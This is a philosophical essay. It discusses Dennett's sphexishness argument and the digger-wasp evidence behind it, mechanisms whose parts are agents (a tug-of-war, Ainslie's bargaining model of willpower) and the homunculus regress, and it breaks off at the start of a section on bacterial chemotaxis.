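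In *overview of my work in philosophy* (2010), Dennett traced the argument to a section of his 1969 book and called it the foundation of everything he had done since. A brain reacts to the physical features of the signals that reach it, and those features don't settle what the signals mean. Evolution could still design brains whose responses would, over the long run, very reliably suit what the signals meant. Dennett concluded that brains can only approximate the responsiveness to meanings that people take for granted when they talk about minds. In his terms, a brain is a "syntactic engine", which works by the form of its signals, but it can mimic a "semantic engine", which would respond to what they mean.

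This argument needs a qualification, because a creature with misleading evidence can respond inappropriately without being irrational. *Dennett's Compatibilism Considered* (Puttergill, 1997) describes a thirsty man who drinks aphid poison, believing it is water. He drinks the liquid intentionally, though he doesn't intentionally drink poison. Drinking it may kill him, but it was reasonable given what he believed. An inappropriate response shows imperfect rationality only if the system could have done better by making better use of its information. The wasp with the counter meets this condition, because she received the information that the cricket had moved four times but couldn't retain it.

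A non-mechanical mind that learned about the world through the same senses would have drunk the poison too. Some of the failures that Dennett's argument predicts therefore have nothing to do with mechanism.

### The ordinary and the extended sense

Someone who knows that the wasp's behaviour is tropistic in the ordinary sense can trap it, because they know which stimulus will keep producing the useless response. Someone who knows that a person is tropistic in the extended sense knows only that some circumstance would defeat her, not which one, and has no reason to expect her to behave rigidly tomorrow. The extended sense also doesn't distinguish her from the wasp, which is tropistic in that sense too.

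Dennett claims only that each finite system has some weakness, not that every response it makes is rigid or that one circumstance would defeat all systems. The two senses of "tropistic" are easy to confuse, and a reader who learns that all human behaviour is tropistic may wrongly imagine people making forty pointless trips to a burrow.

Dennett's claim is also about how systems work, and doesn't depend on the words used to explain them. He partly obscures this when he says that any system that can be explained mechanistically must be tropistic in the extended sense, which suggests that the explanation makes it tropistic. Describing a system differently doesn't change what it can do, so a wasp described as an anxious mother would still be stuck in her loop. In the reconstruction, N is a number of states, whether those are settings of a counter or combinations of beliefs and intentions. If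 a person can be in only finitely many such combinations, she is tropistic in the extended sense even when every explanation of her behaviour cites her reasons. The reply that mechanisms may themselves contain agents doesn't defeat the argument, because those agents would be finite too.

The system is limited because it is finite. The mathematician Alan Turing described idealised computers that follow a short list of rules but have an unlimited tape for storing symbols. Each step of such a machine has a simple mechanistic explanation, yet the machine can count for ever and still distinguish each number from the next. The reconstruction does not apply to it because the tape gives it an unlimited number of states. Nobody can build such a machine, so Dennett could reasonably treat every actual mechanism as finite.

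### Imperfect rationality

Dennett considered two possible conclusions about people. One is that they are finite mechanisms and so are not rational after all. The other is that they plainly are rational and so must have an infinite, non-mechanical mind that physiologists will never reach. He thought the evidence counted against an infinite mind, because only perfection would support that conclusion, and people make a thousand lapses and blunders for every stroke of genius by an Einstein or a Shakespeare.

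Dennett had a different answer to the suggestion that people are not rational. He argued that we call the wasp's behaviour "merely" mechanical because its explanation is so short. If a physiologist handed us "twenty volumes of fine print" containing the design of one man's behavioural control system, the word "merely" would lose most of its force. Dennett thought that philosophers' liking for simple examples had misled them. They extended their conclusions about the knee jerk, or the man whose lesion stops him from saying "father", to complex behaviour, although those conclusions depended on the examples being simple.

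But the length of the explanation can't be quite what matters. A neurologist might need twenty volumes to explain the epileptic discharge that makes a man kick somebody, and the kick would still not be an action. A long explanation at best indicates that the behaviour varies with relevant circumstances, as a knee jerk does not. A better test, which Dennett suggested later in the essay, is whether an input has its effect as information or by a short circuit. If somebody creeps up behind a man and yells "flinch, please!" in his ear, the man will flinch, but he will not have complied with the request, since any loud noise would have had the same effect. When someone persuades him with an argument, sound waves again strike his ear, but a different argument might have had a different result.

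In Dennett's view, the finitude of human beings does imply that they are imperfectly rational, since no one could design a human being to respond rationally to every contingency. He called this "hardly an alarming or counter-intuitive finding", and it doesn't show which human responses are irrational. Given its circuits, the desk calculator had to answer 108 when someone multiplied 18 by 6, but this casts no doubt on its arithmetic, because 108 is the right answer. Similarly, a neurologist might show that a woman's brain had to lead her to conclude that she had left the oven on. To find out whether her conclusion was rational, one would still have to ask what evidence she had.

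A broken calculator that always displays 108 would also correctly answer the question in the calculator example. The working calculator differs because it would have shown 114 if someone had multiplied 19 by 6. Its answer was inevitable given the question and the circuits, but it still depended on the question. The example doesn't settle whether such a machine has reasons for its answers, but it shows that an inevitable response can be sensitive to the considerations that make it correct.

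On Dennett's account, mechanistic explanation keeps one advantage, which is that it can predict lapses in rationality. The intentional stance presupposes rationality, so nobody can predict a lapse from that stance alone. Someone who knows the system's design or physical state can in principle predict any lapse that isn't truly random. Chess players do make predictions like "He'll forget all about your knight after you move the queen", but Dennett regarded these as loose generalisations about human frailty. He thought that anyone who supported them rigorously would be predicting from the design or physical stance.

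Dennett also imagined a lapse that no one would expect without knowing the person's design. A mad scientist studies a man's brain and discovers that flashing the letters of the alphabet in his eyes at a certain speed would make him believe that Mao is God. The letters are no evidence for the belief, and they work only because the man's design is imperfectly rational. He would have this weakness even if nobody ever discovered it, and he might still reason perfectly well about other things, such as his taxes.

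Puttergill accepts that Dennett has made intentional explanations compatible with mechanistic ones, but argues that he has done so by using too weak a notion of rationality. For Dennett, rationality is a matter of design. On the view Puttergill considers intuitive, people who hold someone responsible assume that he himself causes what he does. A thermostat fails this condition because earlier events in its surroundings cause it to switch the heating on. Adding sub-routines would not help, since earlier events would cause the improved thermostat's behaviour too. The objection doesn't affect the tropism argument, but it shows that the twenty volumes can reassure only people who were worried about rigidity, not those who think agents aren't responsible for any behaviour that has sufficient earlier causes.

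### Sphexishness in *Elbow Room*

Dennett returned to the wasp in his book *Elbow Room* (1984). By then Douglas Hofstadter had coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour like the wasp's, and Dennett used it to name a fear about free will, namely that people too are at the mercy of causes outside their control and their greater complexity only hides this. According to Strander, Dennett saw the story as an "intuition pump", a thought experiment that draws attention to certain features of a case. This one leaves out complexity, and so encourages people to infer from the wasp's rigidity that they themselves are not rational.

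The book also describes a perfect semantic engine, an ideal that finite creatures fall short of. Such an engine would be sensitive to every nuance of meaning and could never get stuck in a loop like the wasp's. Dennett held that it is physically impossible.

Dennett argued that adding a monitor to detect pointless repetition in a creature's behaviour could not fully protect it from sphexishness, because no finite mechanism can monitor itself perfectly. He appealed to Turing's 1936 result on the halting problem, which showed that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever.

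Turing's theorem concerns machines with unlimited memory. If a machine has finitely many states and its input never changes, a sufficiently large watcher outside it can detect any endless loop by waiting for a state to recur. But a watcher inside a creature is part of the creature, and together they still have finitely many states. If their input never changes, they must eventually repeat a cycle of their own, which may be longer and less obvious than the wasp's. Dennett's conclusion about self-watching therefore still holds, though for finite creatures this counting argument supports it more directly than Turing's theorem does.

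### Strander's doubt about "some"

Dennett presented his argument as a response to MacIntyre, but it is doubtful whether MacIntyre had made the mistake that it corrects. Strander reconstructs the reasoning that Dennett attributes to him:

1. Any system that has a mechanistic explanation is tropistic.
2. If a system is tropistic, there are logically relevant considerations that do not affect it.
3. If there are logically relevant considerations that do not affect a system, it is not rational.
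4. If a system is not rational, the intentional stance does not apply to it.
5. So the intentional stance does not apply to any system that has a mechanistic explanation.

Dennett accepts the claim about tropism but rejects the third line, because he thinks rationality comes in degrees. Strander agrees about this but doubts that MacIntyre held the third line, since MacIntyre had called behaviour rational if "some logically relevant consideration" can influence it. Dennett has to read "some" as "any", so that a single blind spot destroys rationality. Strander finds it more natural to read it as "at least one". A system with many blind spots could then be rational, and MacIntyre's definition would be close to Dennett's own view. Strander adds that MacIntyre never mentions tropisms and starts from the definition of rationality, whereas Dennett's version introduces it only after the claim about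 mechanism.

Another part of Dennett's essay supports Strander. When Dennett discusses brainwashing, he uses MacIntyre's phrase himself. He says that a man is not responsible for where an induced belief or desire leads him if it is fixed and obsessive, but that he is responsible for keeping it if a relevant consideration can still influence it. Dennett can't mean that every relevant consideration must be able to influence it, because by his own argument no finite person can be influenced by all of them.

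Taken literally, however, "at least one" is too weak. The wasp responds to at least one relevant fact, because she fetches the cricket when it has moved. MacIntyre seems to have had in mind particular behaviour and the considerations someone might raise about it. On this reading, the man on his way to the station is behaving rationally if news about the trains would stop him, even if he can't reason well about other things, such as his brother. Dennett's argument is then sound against anyone who thinks rationality must be perfect, but MacIntyre need not have thought so.

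### What the wasps did

The French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre ran the forty trials and described them in 1879. In *The Sphex story*, Keijzer (2013) traced how the anecdote reached Dennett and compared it with what Fabre and later observers found. Their results are much more mixed than Wooldridge's version suggests.

Fabre moved one wasp's cricket forty times, and each time she went down into the burrow alone. The other wasps he tested in her colony were just as persistent. Then he tried a colony of the same species some distance away. After two or three trials, a wasp took hold of the cricket by its antennae and dragged it straight in. Her neighbours did the same, some sooner and some later. The next day, in another place, the wasps went down alone every time he moved the cricket. Fabre decided that the persistent wasps were the majority, though Keijzer notes that he gave no reason. Fabre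 rejected evolution and believed that God had created each species together with its behaviour, so unchanging instincts suited his views.

The American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham repeated the test with a *Sphex* wasp that hunts grasshoppers. On each of the first two days, she put her prey back at the entrance four times, then dragged it straight in the fifth time. On the last day, she dragged it straight in after seven removals. The Peckhams tested only this one wasp, but her behaviour refutes the claim that every *Sphex* repeats the routine endlessly.

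Keijzer thinks Wooldridge probably took the story from *The Science of Life* (1931), by H. G. Wells, Julian Huxley and G. P. Wells, which Wooldridge listed among his references. That book reports the Peckhams' result in the same paragraph as Fabre's. Wooldridge left out the Peckhams' result. He also left out Fabre's name, which made the story harder for readers to check. Dennett kept citing the wasp for thirty years, Hofstadter brought the story to a wide audience, and other philosophers and cognitive scientists repeated it as established fact. Dennett eventually acknowledged, in *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking* (2013), that the usual account is oversimplified.

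By then biologists had tested the behaviour much more carefully. In a study published in 1985, Jane Brockmann tested 31 wasps of the Peckhams' species. She moved each wasp's prey to fifteen different places, two to eight centimetres from the burrow, in random order. Twelve wasps repeated the visit all fifteen times. Ten broke out of the loop and dragged the prey in from one of the new places, five gave up searching for it, and four did not finish for other reasons. When Brockmann retested fourteen of the wasps, four stayed in the loop and five broke out. The repetition is therefore fairly common but not universal, and fifteen trials can't show that the most persistent wasps would never have stopped.

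The repetition may also be useful. In 1959 Walter Teschner reported that some wasps of a related genus, *Ammophila*, go into the burrow head first and turn round inside, so that they come out facing their prey and can pull it in. A wasp that skips this visit has to learn to turn round somewhere else. Even so, these wasps stopped repeating the visit after three or four trials. Brockmann thought that the repeated visits of the wasps she studied were almost certainly adaptive, because prey easily gets stuck when a wasp pulls it in backwards.

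Dennett said that a response is appropriate or inappropriate relative to stipulated ends. The wasp's fortieth visit to her burrow is pointless if she goes down only to inspect it, but as useful as her first if she goes down to turn round. An experimenter who is wrong about what a repeated response is for may therefore mistake it for a tropism.

In some species the visits do seem to be inspections, and the wasps make flexible use of what they find. Gerard Baerends and his wife studied an *Ammophila* species in which each female looks after several nests at once. By changing the contents of artificial plaster nests, they showed that a visiting wasp checks her larva and its remaining food, and that what she finds affects how many caterpillars she brings for the rest of that day and even the next. Yet when Baerends moved a caterpillar at the burrow entrance, he could make a wasp of the same species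 repeat her routine up to twenty times. A wasp can be flexible in one part of her work and rigid in another, so her failure in the cricket test is poor evidence about the rest of her behaviour.

One of Teschner's wasps even overcame a natural version of the test. She was nesting on a steep slope, and six times her caterpillar slipped away before she could seize it from the entrance. The seventh time she gripped it by the middle, dragged it up above the hole, held it back with her legs while she turned, and pulled it in.

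Another of Fabre's observations of rigid behavior better illustrates Dennett's point. One of his wasps was dragging a large bush-cricket by its antennae when he cut them off. She took hold of the stumps. He cut off the stumps, and she pulled the insect by one of the small feelers beside its mouth. When he removed the feelers, she tried to grip its smooth head, which was too big for her jaws. She never tried a leg, even when he put one in front of her. When he came back two hours later, she had gone and the prey was still there. Like the wasp that Dennett's readers redesign, she got around several obstacles before meeting one she could not.

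Fabre also stole the prey and the egg from a burrow that a wasp was sealing. The wasp went in, stayed for a few moments, came out and carefully sealed the empty burrow. He found it still shut and empty almost a week later. This is a better example of a tropism in the ordinary sense than the repeated visits, because it is hard to think of any purpose the sealing could have served.

Dennett's general conclusion doesn't depend on how the wasps behaved. A wasp that drags her cricket in on the fifth trial is still finite, so there is some circumstance she can't handle. The evidence matters more for other writers, who have used the story as proof that insects are automata and as a picture of what people would be if mechanism were true.

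Keijzer suggests two reasons why the anecdote has lasted. The first is that dualists such as Fabre could use it to separate instinct from real minds, while materialists could use it to argue that human intelligence is mechanical too. The second is that it may appeal to the way people perceive agents. In one experiment, people stopped seeing moving shapes as alive when they controlled the display themselves, and the experimenter in the story seems to have complete control of the wasp. Malcolm's technician has the same kind of control over the boy who chases the ball. Keijzer offers this only as a hypothesis, but if he is right, the story may persuade people for reasons largely unrelated to the wasp's flexibility. An experimenter who kept moving a man's keys could also make him keep going back for them, and nobody would conclude that the man did not want to drive home.

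## Mechanisms whose parts are agents, and the tug-of-war

An explanation can mention a man's beliefs and still treat him as a mechanism, as Dennett conceded in his 1973 essay before introducing the three stances. If a man's belief that a gun is loaded brings on a heart attack, the belief acts much as a blocked artery might. The explanation is intentional in Dennett's sense only if the belief leads him to do something such as drop to the floor. Similarly, the thought of a narrow escape from a rattlesnake may simply make a man shudder, or it may lead him to refuse to pick up a snake.

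Dennett held that a claim like the one about the heart attack needs the same evidence as any other causal claim. A doctor would have to show that nothing else inside or outside the man was enough to bring on the attack, and that the belief produced it in a law-governed way under those conditions. The man has no special authority about the cause, because he knows only that the attack followed the belief.

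An illness can be open to both mechanistic and intentional explanation. A desire might simply cause a man's legs to become paralysed, as worry might cause a rash. Or he might become paralysed deliberately, because he wants people to wait on him and believes that his relatives ought to feel guilty. Dennett used this contrast to distinguish the two kinds of explanation, and he counted the first case as mechanistic. So by his own account, a mechanistic explanation may mention desires, as long as it doesn't use them to present the behaviour as reasonable.

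This concession covers only things that happen to people, such as heart attacks, ulcers and shudders, and nobody has an ulcer as a means to an end. It leaves open whether a mechanism can include agents who pursue goals and choose means to them. One view is that it can, so long as the explanation does not depend on the goals. That condition is ambiguous, as the example of a tug-of-war shows.

### The tug-of-war

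A red team and a blue team, each with eight people, pull on opposite ends of a rope. Each member of the red team pushes against the ground with a force of 500 newtons, and each member of the blue team with 480. Each person has a mass of 80 kg, and the rope's mass is negligible.

- The red team's total force is 8 × 500 = 4,000 N.
- The blue team's total force is 8 × 480 = 3,840 N.
- The net force is 160 N towards the red side.
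- The total mass is 16 × 80 = 1,280 kg.
- The acceleration is 160 ÷ 1,280 = 0.125 m/s².

Starting from rest, the rope and both teams move one metre towards the red side in the first four seconds. If the red team needs four metres to win, it wins after eight seconds.

The pullers are agents who want to win, and they lean back and dig in their heels because they believe this will help. They are also the parts of a mechanism in the current sense, since their activities and their arrangement along the rope produce its motion. But the calculation uses only forces and masses. If sixteen 80 kg powered winches replaced the pullers, and each pushed against the ground as hard as the person it replaced, the rope would still accelerate at 0.125 m/s². Once the forces and masses are fixed, the acceleration doesn't depend on what the pullers want or whether they want anything.

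The people and the winches may behave differently, however, once somebody responds to the state of the contest. After four seconds the blue team sees that it is losing. Its members change their grip and start heaving together, which raises each person's force to 510 N. The net force is now 80 N towards the blue side. The rope is moving at 0.5 m/s towards the red side, and it slows by 0.0625 m/s every second. It stops after eight more seconds and two more metres, one metre short of a red victory, and then moves back, whereas winches with a fixed output of 480 N would have lost.

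An observer would naturally explain the rise in the blue team's force by saying that its members did not want to lose, saw that they were losing and knew a better way to pull. A designer could fit the winches with a controller that increases their force whenever the rope slips away. The winches might then recover as the people did, but the designer would have built in part of what the people's goal contributes.

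So once the forces are known, the goals do not explain the acceleration at a given moment, but they help explain why the forces were what they were and how they changed. Malcolm's technician could leave the ball out of his predictions of the boy's movements for much the same reason. The ball had already affected the boy's brain, just as the pullers' wish to win has already affected how hard they pull. The wish still affects the outcome, even though the calculation omits it. If one red puller had taken a bribe and dropped to 300 N, the rope would have moved the other way from the start.

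### Ainslie's mechanistic will

Goals are harder to leave out of the psychiatrist George Ainslie's explanation of willpower in *'Free Will' as Recursive Self-Prediction*. He argues that the will is mechanistic as well as deterministic, meaning that it is "the outgrowth of a specifiable interaction of simpler processes". His sense of "mechanistic" is close to Machamer and colleagues' and far from Malcolm's, because the simpler processes all seek rewards. He describes a population of partly conflicting interests in place of a self that governs a person's choices. An interest is a group of reward-seeking processes that share a goal, such as staying sober or having a drink now.

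The interests conflict because of the way people value rewards that they must wait for. Economists usually assume that each further unit of delay removes the same proportion of a reward's value, which is exponential discounting. Ainslie (2003), in *A Selectionist Model of the Ego*, cites many experiments on people and other animals in which a hyperbolic formula fits choices better:

V = A / (1 + kD)

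Here V is the present value of the reward, A its amount, D the delay and k a measure of impatience.

The formula predicts that preferences can reverse as time passes. When Ainslie asked rooms full of people to choose between a cheque for $100 they could cash at once and one for $200 they could cash in three years, more than half usually chose the $100. When he added six years to both delays, almost everyone chose the $200. Scott-Kakures quotes the example in *Breakdown of Will*, a review of Ainslie's 2001 book of the same name.

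Suppose k is 0.5 per year. The $200 cheque is worth 200 ÷ 2.5 = $80 at a delay of three years, which is less than $100. With six years added, the smaller cheque is worth 100 ÷ 4 = $25 and the larger one 200 ÷ 5.5, or about $36. Someone who discounted exponentially, by a quarter each year, would also prefer the $100 today, since the larger cheque would be worth about $84. But she would still prefer the smaller cheque with six years added, because it would be worth about $18 and the larger one about $15.

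A hyperbolic discounter can therefore make a plan in the morning that she will want to break by noon. Scott-Kakures gives the example of the writer John Cheever, who recorded in his journals that he woke at three in the morning disgusted by drink and reached for the whiskey bottle each noon. In Ainslie's view, people who sincerely intend to stay sober have to find a way to influence what they will do later, when they want something else.

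One way is to choose a whole series of rewards at once. Suppose that a drink this evening is worth 60 units to a woman as she reaches for it, that a clear head tomorrow is worth 100, and that k is 1 per day. Waiting a day halves the value of the clear head to 50, so she drinks. But if she has to make the same choice for several evenings together, the totals change:

| Evenings decided together | Drinking every evening | Abstaining every evening |
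|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 50 |
| 2 | 90 | 83 |
| 3 | 110 | 108 |
| 4 | 125 | 128 |

With four evenings at stake, she prefers to abstain. This result depends on the shape of the curve. If each day's delay halved the value of a reward, abstaining would be worth five-sixths as much as drinking, no matter how many evenings she added together.

But the table leaves out the option of drinking tonight and abstaining on the other three evenings. The total would then be 138, which is better than either policy. She can make the same calculation tomorrow, and so may never abstain. Ainslie regards this temptation to make an exception "just this once" as the hard problem of the will.

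Ainslie's solution is for her to treat tonight's choice as a test case. If she drinks, she will expect to drink on later evenings too, and the exception will no longer seem available. If she abstains, she has some reason to expect to keep abstaining, which gives her more to lose by drinking tomorrow. Ainslie calls this recursive self-prediction, because her prediction of her later choices affects her present choice, which then affects the prediction.

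He compares the situation to a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Rival nations play a repeated version of the game when they avoid using nuclear weapons for fear that one use would make nuclear warfare widespread. The woman's successive selves resemble these nations because they share some goals and dispute others. Unlike a rival nation, though, tomorrow's self can't punish today's. It can only lose confidence in the plan and drink too.

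Ainslie demonstrated the incentives to an audience at a conference in 2003. He asked them to imagine him going along the rows and letting each person say "cooperate" or "defect". A person who defected would receive one euro, while one who cooperated would earn ten cents for everyone, including herself. The game would stop at an unpredictable point after at least twenty people had played, and each person was to care only about her own winnings.

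If twenty people play and all cooperate, each gets two euros; if all defect, each gets one. But anyone who cooperates gives up ninety cents at once, so cooperating pays only if it leads at least ten later players to cooperate who would otherwise have defected. A player's decision therefore depends on the pattern of earlier moves and whether hers will change it. Ainslie points out that as long as she knows the others want to maximise their winnings, she gains nothing from knowing whether they are greedy or devious.

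The example is a mechanism whose parts are agents, and their goals are part of the explanation. If the players had wanted to lose money, or had not cared about it, the same sequence of earlier moves would have led to different choices. Similarly, if the drink were worth 40 units to the drinker instead of 60, she would abstain even when deciding about a single evening. So Ainslie's explanation does not meet the condition that an explanation must not rely on goals. It does leave out a further agent, above the interests, whose goal is self-control.

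### How good the evidence is

Experiments support the claim about series of rewards better than the claim about test cases. In a study by Kirby and Guastello, students chose once a week for five weeks between a smaller sum of money immediately and a larger sum a week later. They chose the larger sum substantially more often when they had to decide for all five weeks together, and the effect was greater when the reward was pizza. Rats also waited more often for the larger amount of sugar water when one choice applied to three trials. The rat result suggests that the effect comes from how animals add up delayed rewards and doesn't depend on a culture that praises willpower.

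The test-case claim is about people who remain free to choose differently next time. Kirby and Guastello told some students who were choosing week by week that their present choice might indicate what they would choose later. These students chose the larger sum more often than those who heard no such suggestion, though less often than those who had to decide for all five weeks at once. In a study of smokers and non-smokers that Ainslie describes, the smokers were more impatient at first, but became more patient both when they had to choose for the whole series and when the experimenters only suggested the connection. The non-smokers did not become more patient. Ainslie takes this to mean that they were already using a strategy like this, but it might also mean that they had less room to improve.

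Ainslie (2007), in *Can Thought Experiments Prove Anything About the Will?*, admits that such results are suggestive but not proof. Experimenters cannot vary a person's private predictions from outside the way they can vary a sum of money. Asking people directly did not help much. When he asked people trying to break a bad habit whether a lapse today would make it harder to resist tomorrow, they were almost as likely to answer no as yes. His lecture game was a poor experiment because people's awareness of the social situation greatly affected how they played.

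He therefore relies on thought experiments. In one he devised with John Monterosso, a smoker who is trying to quit craves a cigarette. An angel tells her that she will smoke a pack a day from tomorrow, whatever she does now. Refusing the cigarette then seems pointless. If the angel says instead that she will never smoke again after today, refusing seems unnecessary. Refusing seems worth the effort only when her future smoking is in doubt, so this one cigarette must matter to her as a precedent.

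The thought experiment makes it plausible that precedent gives people a reason to resist, but it doesn't show that they usually resist for that reason. They may also resist out of habit, out of fear of what a friend will think, or by looking away. In *Is resolve mainly about resisting hyperbolic discounting?*, Ross objects that Ainslie overemphasizes the discounting of future rewards as the problem willpower has to overcome. If Ross is right, bargaining with one's later selves explains only part of what people call willpower.

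### Whether the interests are parts, and whether they have reasons

A critic might doubt that the interests are parts of a person in the way that the pullers are parts of a tug-of-war, since the pullers exist at the same time and can be counted. The psychologist Howard Rachlin objected that the bargaining model requires interacting parts inside the person. Ainslie and Gault (1997) denied this in *Intention isn't indivisible*, holding that the model needs only one person who wants different things at different times. In the lecture game too, each player moves once and then has to accept what later players do.

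But Ainslie also writes as though several interests compete at the same moment, and compares them to bidders in a market for control of the person's behaviour. Whether his explanation is strictly mechanistic then depends on what counts as a part. A mechanism in Machamer and colleagues' sense requires organised entities and activities, and a sequence of states in one brain may meet this requirement as well as separate modules would. The model's predictions are the same on either reading, because they depend on what the person wants at each time and what she expects to do later.

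A more serious worry is that such theories merely redescribe the conflict. If a woman first refuses a drink and then takes it, one can always say that an interest in staying sober was in control and then an interest in drinking. *From dual systems to dual function* concludes that theories in behavioural economics and psychology that divide an agent in two, for example into an impulsive and a reflective system, don't meet the standards of causal explanation. It recommends treating the division as one between functions, without assigning them to particular brain structures. Scott-Kakures asks a related question about Ainslie's account, whether hyperbolic discounting explains weakness of will or only represents it.

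This worry applies less to Ainslie's theory than to a simple division into two systems, because the theory makes a prediction that the bare description does not. People should become more patient when they decide about several occasions together, and in the experiments they did. But the curve summarizes how people and animals choose without explaining what in the brain produces those choices.

The philosopher Michael Bratman raised a different objection to Ainslie's earlier work, and Scott-Kakures thinks it is still pressing. Suppose a man abstained yesterday and takes this as a sign that he will abstain today. He seems to be predicting his behaviour from evidence, as an observer might, when he should be deciding what to do. Yesterday's abstention does not obviously give him a reason to abstain now.

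On Ainslie's account, the man's expectation of staying sober changes what he stands to lose by drinking. If drinking tonight would make him lose three further sober evenings that he values, that is a reason not to drink, and it makes abstaining sensible given what he wants and believes. The explanation is then both mechanistic and intentional. If the expectation simply stopped his hand, it would be like the belief that caused the heart attack in Dennett's contrast, and Ainslie would have explained an inhibition that had nothing to do with the man's reasons.

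This reply works only if drinking tonight would make later lapses more likely, and it is partly circular. He has a reason to abstain tonight because he expects that doing so will lead him to abstain later, and on later evenings he will have the same reason. A man who is sure he will fail has equally consistent grounds for drinking. The bargaining does not determine which expectation he starts with, so that has to come from his past behaviour or from what he happens to notice.

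Ainslie accepts this and builds on it. He describes a dieter who guesses that she will resist a tempting dish, which gives her more to lose by eating it. If she then notices a possible excuse, and suspects that she will try it and later judge it a lapse, her confidence falls, and so does her reason to resist. In another case, taken from the psychologist David Premack, a father left his children waiting in the rain while he went to buy cigarettes, realised what this meant about his character, and gave up smoking on the spot. MacIntyre called behaviour rational if a relevant consideration can influence it. On Ainslie's account, the father's smoking meets that test, and the consideration has its effect through the mechanism.

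### Outcomes that nobody aims at

Goals can also help explain an outcome that nobody aimed at. The outcome may look planned, but it results from the actions of people who were each pursuing something else. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick called explanations of such outcomes invisible-hand explanations, after Adam Smith's phrase about markets. In his main example, people pay private agencies for protection, and one agency becomes dominant in a region. The result is something very like a state, although nobody set out to found one.

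In *Invisible-Hand Explanations* (1978), Edna Ullmann-Margalit stressed that an invisible-hand explanation has to describe the process that turns many separate actions into the overall pattern, not just say that nobody intended the pattern. For example, people crossing a lawn each want to reach the door quickly and prefer ground where the grass is already short. After a few weeks, they have worn a single well-placed path that no one designed.

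An invisible-hand explanation leaves out the goal of producing the outcome but keeps other goals. Nobody needs to have wanted a path, but the walkers must have wanted to reach the door, and if the door had been elsewhere, the path would have been too. In the tug-of-war, the rope's movement can be calculated from the forces without knowing anyone's goals. The participants also want the outcome itself. The red team wants the rope to move towards the red side, so if the team wins, the outcome is exactly what its members were trying to bring about, even though their goal doesn't appear in the equation.

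Ainslie compares the ego to Smith's invisible hand, whereas people have traditionally pictured the self as a king over obedient servants or, more recently, as the head of a company or a general. He thinks even companies and armies look like markets when one examines their members' motives, because memos and orders need a good deal of tacit bargaining to back them up. Similarly, a person can develop the ability to keep to long-range plans by trial and error, as she discovers that her present choices predict her later ones, without any part of her having aimed at having a will.

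The comparison fits the general ability better than it fits some of its uses. If a woman deliberately sets the rules of her diet and keeps to them, her success, like a red victory, is no accident. Ainslie describes diets as consciously constructed rules. But he thinks many people are influenced by the same considerations without having made a resolution, and that they describe the influence as habit, intuition or being true to themselves.

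The will's failures give him some further support. If a wise inner governor had designed it for the person's good, it would be surprising that it so often harms her. Ainslie lists four side effects of relying heavily on personal rules:

- People come to value a choice more as a precedent than for its own sake, and so become rigid and less able to enjoy the present.
- A single lapse can damage self-control in all similar situations.
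- People have a motive not to notice their own lapses.
- Clear but crude rules, such as a number of calories, replace subtler judgements.

He connects severe cases of these effects with miserliness, anorexia and obsessive-compulsive personality disorder. A bargaining process could produce such results even though no interest wanted them, as a market can produce a crash. The effects are not decisive evidence of bargaining, since a merely incompetent governor might also produce them.

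### The homunculus regress

Explaining a person's behaviour by agents inside her invites an old objection. Suppose a psychologist says that a woman resists temptation because something inside her weighs the options and resists on her behalf. The resistance of this inner agent, or homunculus, needs an explanation too. If the psychologist explains it by a further agent inside the first, the same problem arises, and if he offers no further explanation, he has left self-control unexplained.

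Ainslie uses this objection against rival theories of willpower. The psychologist Roy Baumeister and others have proposed that self-control works like a muscle, which tires with use and grows stronger with practice. Ainslie asks what directs the muscle. It has to act against whatever the person most wants at the time, so something other than that desire must decide when to use it, and the theory doesn't explain the basis for this decision. It is also unclear why a man would have the strength to resist overeating but not smoking.

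Elsewhere Ainslie compares the will, as traditionally understood, to a canoeist steering through rapids. The canoeist uses skill to ride forces much stronger than himself, but he is made of different stuff from the water. Ainslie wants to make the canoeist out of the rapids, so that foresight and skill develop from the same motives they later steer.

In *Brainstorms* (1978), Dennett argued that homunculi are harmful only when they have the whole ability they are supposed to explain. A theorist may divide an intelligent system into a committee of agents, as long as each is less intelligent than the whole system. She then divides each agent into a committee of still simpler agents, and continues until the agents are so simple that a machine could replace them.

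One can explain how the chess computer's program finds a good move, for example, by describing a clerk who lists the pieces under attack, another who scores the possible replies, and a third who picks the highest score. The third clerk needs to know nothing about chess. One can replace him with clerks who each compare two numbers and report which is larger, and a small electrical circuit can do that job. The agents at the bottom have fixed responses and may be as rigid as the wasp that sealed her empty burrow. The program as a whole still plays well, and it is still tropistic in the extended sense.

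Dennett's condition that the parts be less intelligent than the whole applies only to explanations of intelligence, not to every mechanism. The members of the red team are more intelligent than the moving rope, and a sociologist who explains a fall in youth unemployment doesn't have to assume that young people are simpler than the labour market. There is no regress, because the pullers are not included in the mechanism to explain their own intelligence. An explanation can be informative even when a part has the same kind of ability as the whole. For example, a team can exert 4,000 N because each of its eight members exerts 500 N.

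The important question, then, is whether the parts already have the ability the theorist wants to explain. Ainslie's interests do not have self-control. The interest in drinking wants a drink now, and the interest in sobriety is outbid when the drink is close. The ability to resist appears only when the person's expectations connect her present choice with later ones. In this respect, his account makes progress where the comparison with a muscle does not.

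Ainslie's proposal makes less progress with intelligence. To treat tonight's drink as a test case, the woman has to recognise that later evenings will be similar, imagine what she would do on them and judge whether tonight is a fair exception. Stanovich (2005), in *On the coexistence of cognitivism and intertemporal bargaining*, argues that the proposal therefore hides a form of cognitivism, though one without a homunculus. Rats respond to bundles of choices that an experimenter has made for them, but the woman has to make her own, which requires her to represent the separate decisions and keep the imagined choices distinct from the actual one.

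Ainslie could reply that all her interests use the same memory and imagination, which need no inner governor to run them. He compares a person's cognitive machinery to a factory that runs itself, a picture he associates with Dennett. This reply avoids putting a small, clever bargainer inside each interest, but it leaves memory and imagination to be explained by some other theory, which would have to carry out the rest of Dennett's programme. Bulley and Schacter (2022) find that Ainslie is sometimes unclear about how the mind and brain carry out resolve, partly because evidence is lacking, and they call for cognitive mechanisms that experimenters can test.

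## Goal-directed behaviour without represented goals

Ainslie's drinker has to imagine her later choices to stay sober. A bacterium has no nervous system and presumably imagines nothing, yet it finds its way to food from many starting points. Biologists know almost protein by protein how the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* does this, but people still disagree about whether it has a goal, so the disagreement can't come from ignorance of the mechanism.

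### How a bacterium reaches food

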